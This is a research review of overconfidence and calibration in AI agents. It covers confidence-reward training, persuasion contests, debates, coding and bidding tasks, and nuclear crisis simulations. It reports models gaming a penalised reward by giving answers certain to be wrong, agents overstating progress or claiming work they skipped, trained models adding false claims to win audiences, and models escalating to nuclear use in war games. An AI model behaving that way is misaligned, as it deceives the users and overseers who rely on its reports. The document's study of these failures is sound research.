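| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37 on questions similar to those used in training, but only because the model got more answers right. An ECE of 0.37 is exactly what a model would have if it were right 63% of the time and claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Such a model would also have an AUROC of 0.50, as this one did, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. On other questions, the trained model's accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

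The average probability the model gave to the words of its answer still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. These probabilities were also far too high, but they suggest that the model contained more information about which answers were wrong than its stated confidence conveyed.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The third row of the table shows the remedy that Damani and colleagues tested, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier penalty, which is a proper scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

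p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its average score by giving the answer most likely to be right, which makes p² as large as possible, and reporting that answer's true chance of being right, which makes the second term zero. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence, but −0.63 if it reports 90%. Guessing therefore still raises the score slightly, but only if the reported confidence shows the reader that the answer is a guess.

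RLCR reduced the calibration error on similar questions to 0.03, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error was still 0.21.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of reward schemes on three small models. Training on correctness alone generally produced the most overconfidence, while the RLCR reward produced good calibration at similar accuracy. On the hardest problems in one mathematics collection, for example, one model answered 31% correctly with RLCR and 32% with correctness alone.

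Doubling the Brier penalty changes the average reward for an honest report to p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This reward is negative if p is below 50%. The model can avoid the loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to do this. On questions with missing paragraphs, one model's accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easiest third and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

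When Tan and colleagues trained models with only the Brier penalty and no reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset they tried, leaving the models no more useful than a forecaster who says 50% every day.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In the scheme that links them, a model states its confidence, and an examiner then picks a threshold t at random. If the stated confidence is above t, the examiner marks the answer using the penalty for t. Otherwise the answer counts as "I don't know". Averaged over many thresholds, this scheme rewards both honest confidence and effort. If the examiner picks low thresholds more often than high ones, in the right proportion, the average reward is exactly RLCR's.

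Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to make calibration carry over better to unfamiliar tasks. Their model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. After a wrong answer, the reward penalises high confidence in either. After a right answer, it penalises low confidence in the answer and any gap between the two numbers. They trained two models on mathematics and tested them on other reasoning and factual questions:

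| Training | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | ECE | Qwen3-8B accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

The RL-ARC reward is no longer strictly proper. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40% confidence. This bias toward underconfidence could offset some of the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar tasks, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident. The bias can't explain the whole improvement, because Qwen2.5-7B had an even lower error of 0.15 with only the extra penalty after wrong answers, which doesn't create this bias on its own.

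RL-ARC did little for that model's discrimination. Its AUROC on unfamiliar questions was 0.54 with either method.

All these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading models. The experiments show that these rewards can cause overconfidence, but not how much of the leading models' overconfidence comes from such rewards.

### Competing for an audience

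A model's reward can also depend on whether people prefer its answer to a competitor's. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters or readers. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters. Each character compared two messages, explained what it thought of them and chose one.

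In the first version of the training, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had a stronger model, GPT-4o, check the messages for claims that the source didn't support. The table gives the results for the second version. An untrained copy of the model would win half the time.

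| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch from a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Like the simulated customers, people tended to prefer the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

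Winning and falsehood are less closely linked than the overall pattern suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts won more readers and contained fewer false claims. The models were trained to imitate whole winning messages, including claims that may have had nothing to do with the win. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of competition from that of the training itself.

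These results concern false claims rather than false beliefs. The model had the product description when it called the case silicone, and nobody tested whether it would have acted as if the case were silicone. The claims also weren't about the model's own abilities, but an agent that advertises its services would face the same pressure, because its success rate is also a product detail that a customer may be unable to check.

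### Debating to avoid removal

Instructions can make models exaggerate without any further training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time discuss a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, they told the models that only one participant could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model then rated the debaters' messages for emotional language, flattery, attacks on others and exaggerated claims about their own proposals.

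Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into an "over-competition" score. They also tested a fair judge, a separate model that commented after each round on how correct, clear and original the proposals were:

| Task | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
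| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat had much more effect on tasks with no single right answer. Exaggeration was the most common of the four behaviours, and flattery was rare. Factual accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.50 to 0.26 in the persuasive essays and from 0.28 to 0.10 on the research questions. The fair judge brought accuracy on the research questions back up to 0.21.

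On the search questions, however, the debaters did worse with the judge. They found the right answer 24% of the time in an ordinary debate, 20% under threat, and 10% when the judge was added. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the debaters agree too soon and discouraged the speculative proposals that hard searches need. If so, the judge reduced useful risk-taking along with exaggeration.

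The models also flattered the judge more when it favoured certain debaters regardless of what they wrote, and two of the models exaggerated slightly more. Letting the debaters vote on which proposal was worst reduced the competitive behaviour overall, though their votes became more strategic in later rounds.

Like El and Zou, Ma and colleagues measured what models wrote, which may differ from what the models believed. A debater may call its proposal the best while expecting to lose. Prasad and Nguyen came closer to measuring belief by asking debaters for their chance of winning, but a firmer test would be to let each debater accept or decline a bet on the result.

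### Choosing the most confident agent

Overestimates can win even if no agent exaggerates and no training rewards exaggeration. Suppose a company asks five agents for their chance of completing a task and hires the one that gives the highest number. Each agent's true chance is 60%. Each estimate is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low, so the errors average zero.

At least one agent will estimate 70% in 31 cases out of 32. The hired agent therefore gives an average estimate of 69.4% but succeeds only 60% of the time. The company has selected the overestimates just by choosing the highest number. Economists call a version of this problem the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overrates the prize.

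The rule can also favour agents that are poor judges of themselves. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of success and always says so. Three others have a 60% chance, but each says 80% or 40% with equal probability. The company will hire one of these three whenever at least one of them says 80%, which happens in seven cases out of eight. Overall, the hired agent will claim 79% on average and succeed 61% of the time, while the company could have had 70% by always choosing the first agent. If it makes more copies of the agents it hires most often, it will fill its workforce with the less capable agents.

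Even calibrated agents can cause the problem if they are uncertain about the same thing. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an 80% chance of success for any agent, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. Each agent forms its own impression of the task, which is right three quarters of the time. A calibrated agent should then report 70% confidence if it thinks the task is easy and 50% if it thinks the task is hard.

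If the company asks four such agents and hires the most confident, a hired agent that estimates a 70% chance of success will succeed only 64% of the time. The task is more likely to be hard than that agent's own impression suggests, because the company would have hired it even if the other three had all estimated 50%. The company ignores the evidence in the other estimates when it looks only at the highest. When the agents are calibrated and each one's chance depends only on its own skills, the other estimates contain no such evidence and the highest needs no correction.

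The most confident agent can still be the right one to hire. Damani and colleagues found that stated confidence could help choose among several answers from the same RLCR model, so picking a confident answer can improve accuracy even if the stated confidence is too high. The company should correct that estimate before planning around it. To do so, it needs a separate record of how often hired agents succeeded, because they may have been wrong more often than the rest, and a record of all the agents' estimates wouldn't show this.

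### Who sees the confidence and who pays for mistakes

In bargaining, overconfidence can raise one agent's share of a deal, but it can also prevent the deal. Suppose two agents can share 100 if they agree. If they don't, each has a 50% chance of finding another partner and earning 60, so walking away is worth 30 on average. They give each side what it expects from walking away and split the rest equally. With accurate beliefs, each gets 50.

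If one agent believes it has a 90% chance of finding another partner, it thinks walking away is worth 54. If the other agent knows this and accepts the same way of splitting, the overconfident agent gets 62 and the other gets 38. But if both are this overconfident, together they demand at least 108, so they walk away and average 30 each. As with Heller and Winter's companies, the false belief helps an agent only if the other side concedes.

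When a team shares one reward, an agent that overstates its chances of success may take work from a better teammate and lower the reward for everyone, including itself. So it has no reason to exaggerate unless team members also earn individual rewards. Optimism can still help such teams while they are learning, as in the climbing game, but the agents don't need inflated estimates to benefit from it.

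The table compares these settings with contests over resources, such as two agents claiming the same computing time. Its last column shows which conclusions rest on experiments with AI systems and which rest only on theory.

| Setting | Who sees the agent's confidence | Who checks it | Who pays for errors | Direction of the pressure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested resources | Rivals see claims, but not beliefs | Nobody before a clash | The contestants | Toward bold claims if the prize is large compared with the loss from a clash; otherwise toward caution | Theory: Johnson and Fowler's model |
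| Bids for tasks | The company or user who hires | The hirer, if it keeps records of hired agents | Usually the hirer | Upward, even without exaggeration | Theory: the calculations above |
| Audience contests | Customers, voters or readers | Often nobody | Mostly the audience | Usually toward stronger and less accurate claims | Experiment: El and Zou, on false claims |
| Debate | Opponents and any judge | A fair judge, if there is one | Whoever relies on the result | Upward under threat of removal; weaker with a fair judge | Experiment: Ma and colleagues, on exaggerated claims |
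| Bargaining | The other side, mainly through offers | Nobody until talks fail | Both sides if there is no deal | Upward if the other side gives way; toward accuracy if it won't | Theory: the example above and Heller and Winter's model |
| Shared-goal teams | Teammates | Teammates, through shared results | The whole team | Toward accurate reports, though optimistic learning can help | Theory for reports; experiment for optimistic learning |

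## Whether overconfidence helps or hurts today's AI agents

Training rewards and competition can make AI agents overconfident. To find out whether overconfidence improves or worsens an agent's results, researchers compare the agent's estimates with its record and look at how it acts on those estimates. They have mostly used coding tasks, because automatic tests can check whether a program works.

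### Estimates before, during and after the work

In a February 2026 study, Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that usually involve several files, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One copy of each model wrote a patch, and other copies, which could not run the tests, estimated the chance that it would work. Some made their estimates in advance, after reading the existing code. Others looked at the work when it was a quarter, half or three quarters done, or reviewed the finished patch.

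| Model | Patches that worked | Estimate before | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The reviewers of finished patches were 34 to 55 points too optimistic and could hardly tell good patches from bad ones. Their AUROCs were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, where a coin flip scores 0.5. The copies that had seen only the task and the old code did slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the task is. But 100 tasks are too few to be sure of such small differences, and the GPT reviewer's true score could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.70.

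Confidence usually fell during the work, and at the three-quarter mark Claude was underconfident. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped more. For example, one patch added a single line to a library website's search code. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the new information and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

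When most patches fail, however, a reviewer can improve its calibration just by lowering all its estimates. GPT did this after searching for bugs, lowering its estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones. The rescaling described earlier improved calibration more than the bug search, which left an expected calibration error of 0.30. Neither method gave GPT new information about which patches would work.

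Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These two models seem to have learned something from the search, but there were so few working patches that the difference could be due to chance.

Agreement among several models is weak evidence that they are right when they share the same optimism. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so the models agreed and were right on about 11 tasks in 100. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of those shared predictions were right, or about 17 tasks in 100.

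### Easier tasks and newer models

SWE-bench Pro is hard, and as Moore and Healy pointed out, even a sensible agent tends to overestimate itself on hard tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked closely related models about 93 easier software repairs in April 2026. Here are their estimates beside the advance estimates from the harder set:

| Model | Hard tasks: estimate | Hard tasks: success | Easier tasks: estimate | Easier tasks: success |
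|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on hard tasks) | 70% | 35% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 77% | 81% |

GPT-5.2 was badly overconfident on the hard tasks and clearly underconfident on the easier ones. Claude's estimates were 37 points too high on the hard tasks and 4 points too low on the easier ones. Only Gemini was overconfident on both. The comparison is rough, because agents in the February experiment could read the code before answering, while those in the April one saw only a description of the problem. But each model's success rates on the two sets differ by at least 46 points, and its estimates by at most 13. On this evidence, I would describe GPT-5.2 as a model whose estimates barely respond to difficulty rather than as an overconfident one.

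*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) is the closest check on newer models. It tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, and two small models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Before starting, all three overestimated their chances of success, GLM-5.2 by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one, and the small models by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

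Better calibration can come from greater skill alone. The other small model, Tmax-9B, is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on such tasks. On the easier set, Tmax-9B succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen3.5-9B, while its average estimate was only slightly lower, at 77% compared with about 80%. The best closed systems solve 87% of the harder set, so their average estimate could be at most 13 points too high there. Suvarna and colleagues did not test those systems, and developers who want to know whether the systems are still overconfident will need tasks that the systems often fail.

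### What overestimates cost when failure is expensive

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied how models use estimates of their own success. They first asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success. The more capable Claude models did so less, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

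They then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining earned nothing. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before it considered the next. Every model could solve half the tasks and none could solve the rest, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

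After nine contracts, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time, but some had become much more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning roughly nothing. Capability did not reliably predict performance here either, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the smaller Sonnet models.

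The models that improved made better use of their existing ability to tell which tasks they could do, but that ability itself did not improve much. Suppose an agent accepts 95% of the contracts it can complete and 85% of those it can't, earning an average of 5 cents per contract. If it becomes choosier and accepts 70% and 30% instead, it earns 20 cents. An agent that couldn't tell the two kinds of contract apart would earn nothing on average, however choosy it became.

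Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold, and the thresholds were consistent with risk aversion. By this account, the models chose sensibly and lost money because their estimates were too high. However, each model gave its estimate and decision in the same reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent and slightly weakens the evidence for rationality. The instructions also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could explain some of the apparent risk aversion.

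The better models mainly learned to be cautious. Their acceptance rates fell much further than their estimates of success, so a bias toward declining contracts made up for some of their overconfidence. But these contracts always paid the same, so nobody knows whether the models would have started accepting more again if failure had become cheap.

### Confidence that rises as the work goes on

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chances of success after every step of 499 longer software repairs. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

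This seems to conflict with the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues saw, possibly because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished work to a fresh copy. *Last Step Matters* (August 2026) found that agents' confidence became informative only near the end of a task. In successful runs, the final estimate was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run, and in failed runs it was 6 points below. The pattern held for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. An operator who wanted to stop a failing agent early would have paid for most of the run before the agent's confidence became informative.

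Facing an opponent doesn't reliably lower confidence either. Prasad and Nguyen held their debates between February and May 2025, using ten models. When different models debated each other, their average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended above 75%. As described earlier, even models that were told their odds were exactly even became more confident.

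Each debater gave its estimate just after writing a speech and before reading its opponent's speech for that round. This timing might make a debater optimistic, but a careful one would allow for the speech it hadn't read. Prompting the models to consider how their opponent could win reduced the average rise in their estimates to 3 points. Like the search for bugs, this prompt directed their attention to evidence against themselves.

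### Carrying on when a method isn't working

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents five machine-learning problems from papers published in 2025, without the papers' solutions. The GPT-5 agent beat the existing methods in one of 15 runs. In another run, with a hint about the published solution, the agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for an existing method.

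A Claude Opus 4.5 agent waited hours for a training job that had crashed. It checked the log at least six times and noticed that the file had stopped changing, but assumed the computer was delaying the output. Agents also gave up too soon. One cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty.

The results from Garikaparthi and colleagues do not support the argument that optimism encourages exploration. In more than 20 runs on one of the problems, the agents kept proposing the same basic method under different names. The run that beat the existing methods also beat the published solution, which Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute to a good first idea and careful work, as the agent kept track of its results and changed one thing at a time. But they read transcripts and did not collect probability estimates, so they could not tell whether that agent was less confident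 than the rest. An optimistic message also may not reflect what an agent believes, since *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that agents sometimes claim to have finished work they skipped.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (October 2026) reports that on a task where agents tried to speed up a model's training, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. Running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. The agents were too certain of single measurements, and repeating the promising experiments would have exposed many of the false gains.

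Agents may also act when they should abstain. In *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and 44% of those patches worked. A Gemini model submitted a patch in 70% of runs, and 50% of all its runs produced a working one. If a bad patch does as much harm as a good one does good, 100 runs give the user a net loss of 12 good patches with GPT-5 and a net gain of 30 with Gemini. When the bug had already been fixed, most of the models still edited the correct code. This behavior does not have to come from overconfidence, because an agent that loses nothing by failing should always submit something.

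### Training an agent to predict its own failure

The rewards for honest confidence described earlier mostly apply to single answers. In October, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended them to tasks with many steps. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step, it stated its chance of eventually completing the task. Training scored each estimate against the final result using variants of the Brier score.

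Training reduced the model's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the variant, and its calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this change came from the model learning that it usually failed. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, which were shorter than failed ones. The model also recognised sooner which tasks were too hard for it, and its AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It did not get detectably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, though a model trained on a second set of text games did.

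Better calibration did little to help the model choose tasks. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on, it would have completed about 36% of those without the training and 35% to 36% with it.

However, the training did not visibly reduce the model's task completion rate, which was 20% before and 19% to 20% after. If high confidence had been helping the model persist, lowering that confidence by more than 30 points should have reduced the rate. Hathidara tested this on a small model that had to attempt every task, so the experiment doesn't show how lower confidence would affect an agent that can decide when to quit.

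### Has overconfidence helped any agent?

Overconfidence looks like an advantage in one result. Fradkin and Krishnan used their models' estimates to simulate auctions for the 93 repairs. An agent was paid only if it succeeded and was fined $2 if it failed. It bid the lowest payment at which it expected to break even, and got the job if that bid was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. The limit then became the payment for success. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same success rate, but Gemini won 85% of its auctions and earned a reported $0.30 per task, while GPT-5.2 won 5% and earned less than a cent.

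Gemini beat an underconfident agent, though, not an accurate one. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task and has no computing costs. Under these rules, its results depend on its estimate like this:

| Estimate | Bid | Auctions won | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | $1.17 | 0% | $0 |
| 80% (accurate) | $0.50 | 50% | $0.10 |
| 93% | $0.15 | 85% | $0.05 |

The overconfident agent wins the most work but earns half as much as the accurate one, because it takes jobs that pay too little to cover its fines. Gemini's reported earnings of $0.30 are hard to reconcile with a $2 fine for every failure. To earn that much, it would have had to avoid most of the tasks it would fail, and its estimates were not good enough to do that. Each auction also had only one bidder, so Gemini never took work from a rival.

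The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's study competed against rivals, but the verdicts were too unreliable to show whether confident debaters won more often. The panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38% of cases, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of the time.

Barkan and colleagues came closest to comparing equally able agents, because every model could solve the same half of the contracts. The models that became more cautious earned more. But the models also differed in how well they could tell which contracts they could solve and in their attitude to risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. None of these experiments compared agents that differed only in confidence and were free to act on it.

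### The missing experiment

A researcher could run that comparison with a single model by showing it a record of its past results on similar tasks before each new task. In one condition the model would see its true record, say 50% successes, and in the others it would see a record altered to show 75% or 25%. Fradkin and Krishnan found that a summary of a model's past performance changes its estimates. With true records, the average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. The researcher would still have to offer the model bets at various stakes to check that it acted on the record it saw in each condition.

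All the versions would first attempt every task. If the overconfident version succeeded more often, its confidence would be improving its work, as Compte and Postlewaite suggest it can for people. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference would take about 1,600 tasks per version, far more than the 100 that Kaddour and colleagues used.

The versions would then choose which tasks to accept. If a failure loses a quarter of what a success gains, all three would probably accept and do equally well. If it loses half as much, the underconfident version would probably decline by mistake. If it loses twice as much, the overconfident version would probably accept by mistake. A fourth version would see the true record but be told to accept tasks with a lower chance of success. If it did as well as the overconfident version, any benefit of overconfidence would come from taking more risk, not from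 the false belief.

A competitive trial could let pairs of agents claim the same block of computing time, with both losing time if they clash. Each version of the agent would face every other version and copies of itself. In one setup, agents could not see each other's beliefs, and the overconfident agent would also face an accurate one that weighs the prize against the time lost in a clash. In another, rivals could see each other's records and learn from repeated meetings. The researcher should then add an accurate agent with a published rule that it will always claim, to test whether rivals give way to it as readily as to the overconfident one.

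In a second trial, customers could hire agents based on their reported confidence. The researcher would need to control what the agents know, because agents may exaggerate to get work. In *The Confidence Game* (October 2026), a model that had been told its true chances still reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. *Agora* (July 2026), an auction system, corrects agents' bids with a separate program, which cut one Grok model's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.02. The same agents could bid with and without this correction, which would vary their reports without changing their ability. The researcher could then compare what the agents earned with what their customers got.

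## What goes wrong when overconfident agents deal with each other and with people

Suppose two AI agents that work for different companies dispute 100 hours of computing time. They can split the hours or fight, in which case the winner gets all 100 and each agent loses 10. If the first agent thinks it would win 70% of the time, it expects 60 hours from a fight and won't accept less. If the second thinks it would win 60% of the time, it won't accept less than 50. Together they demand at least 110 hours, so no split satisfies both. If they knew their true odds were 55% and 45%, they would accept as little as 45 and 35, and both would prefer any split that gave the first agent between 45 and 65 hours to a fight.

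A little overconfidence wouldn't prevent a deal. The pair would lose 20 in total by fighting, so they can still agree as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 120%.

### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

Wars raise the same puzzle, because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be a settlement that both prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states sometimes fail to find one. He thought that conflicting estimates of who would win don't fully explain this, because rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates conflict, each must know something the other doesn't, such as how good its troops are, and they could avoid the war by sharing what they know.

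States may not share information about their strength honestly, however, because a state that seems strong gets a better deal. A weak state therefore has a reason to claim to be strong, so its rival has a reason to doubt the claim. Fearon's other main explanation is that one side may be unable to bind itself to a settlement. A rising power, for example, might promise to respect a border and break that promise once it is stronger.

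Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that optimism on both sides can't cause a war between rational opponents if war requires both to choose it. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might want to play with a 4, which beats three numbers and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way and will play only with a 4 or higher, so her 4 can't win. Once both give up on 4s, a 5 can't win either. If they play only with 6s, they always tie and lose the fee, so neither plays.

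Each side should treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence that it has overestimated its own chances. The debaters that Prasad and Nguyen studied did the opposite, and often both ended up more than 75% sure of winning. If two agents who were each 75% sure of winning disputed the computing time, each would demand 65, and they could agree only if a fight would take at least 25 from each of them. Fey and Ramsay extend their result to leaders who make certain mistakes in handling information, but accept that other mistakes could let mutual optimism cause a war.

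Slantchev and Tarar object in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that Fey and Ramsay's model lets either side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the more usual model, one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose the second agent in the dispute is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and only it knows which. It will accept an offer of 60 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak.

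The first agent could offer 60, which any opponent would accept, and keep 40. If it offers 30 instead, a weak opponent accepts, leaving the first agent 70, while a strong one fights, leaving it 20 on average. The low offer is therefore worth 45 on average, so the first agent makes it and ends up in a fight half the time.

Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism because the first agent is hopeful enough to make a low offer and the second is strong enough to refuse it. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that the first agent is only gambling on its offer and has no private reason to expect victory. They also show that when either side can start a war, optimism on one side is enough to create a risk of war. War can break out even when neither side is optimistic.

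The first agent's beliefs in this example are perfectly calibrated, since half of its opponents are strong. Better calibration would therefore not prevent these fights, though it would prevent the failed deal between the agents at 70% and 60%. An independent check on the second agent's strength would prevent all of the fights and save the pair an average of 10 per dispute.

We don't know how often AI agents' deals fail in this way. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites research that found language models are more inclined than people to reach agreement, which may produce more deals but less equal ones.

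### Escalation in simulated crises

Language models have been less accommodating in war games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model forecast its rival's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Actions were scored on a scale, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. In the last column of the table, a positive number means that rivals were more aggressive than the model forecast.

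| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | −55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | +43 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents.

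GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint from its rivals but used nuclear weapons in the fewest games, while Claude, whose forecasts were nearly unbiased on average, used nuclear weapons in the most. If false hopes about rivals were the main cause of escalation, GPT-5.2 should have escalated most. These results therefore don't support the idea that more accurate forecasts would have prevented escalation. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only three models and an average error near zero can hide large errors in both directions.

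Overconfidence did matter at some moments. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

Boldness did not reliably make rivals back down, contrary to what the argument from commitment suggests. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

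A game's goals and rules seem to strongly affect how a model plays. GPT-5.2 lost all of Payne's games without a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. With a deadline, it used these weapons in every game and won 75%. Every game had a winner, so a model that held back to avoid a nuclear war could still lose.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar game in which the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, even when one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't tell why their results differ from Payne's.

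*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is a larger test, with 320 games and four models. When the agents knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, even with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which had kept the peace in every ordinary game. A known ending gives agents less to gain from keeping the peace, because nobody can reward or punish what they do in the last round. Adding players also made war more common. Letting the agents communicate reduced it, and cut GPT-5 Mini's war rate by 45 percentage points.

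None of these experiments varied a model's confidence while keeping its goals the same, so they can't show how much escalation overconfidence causes. They support changing agents' goals and deadlines, and letting agents talk, more than they support relying on calibration.

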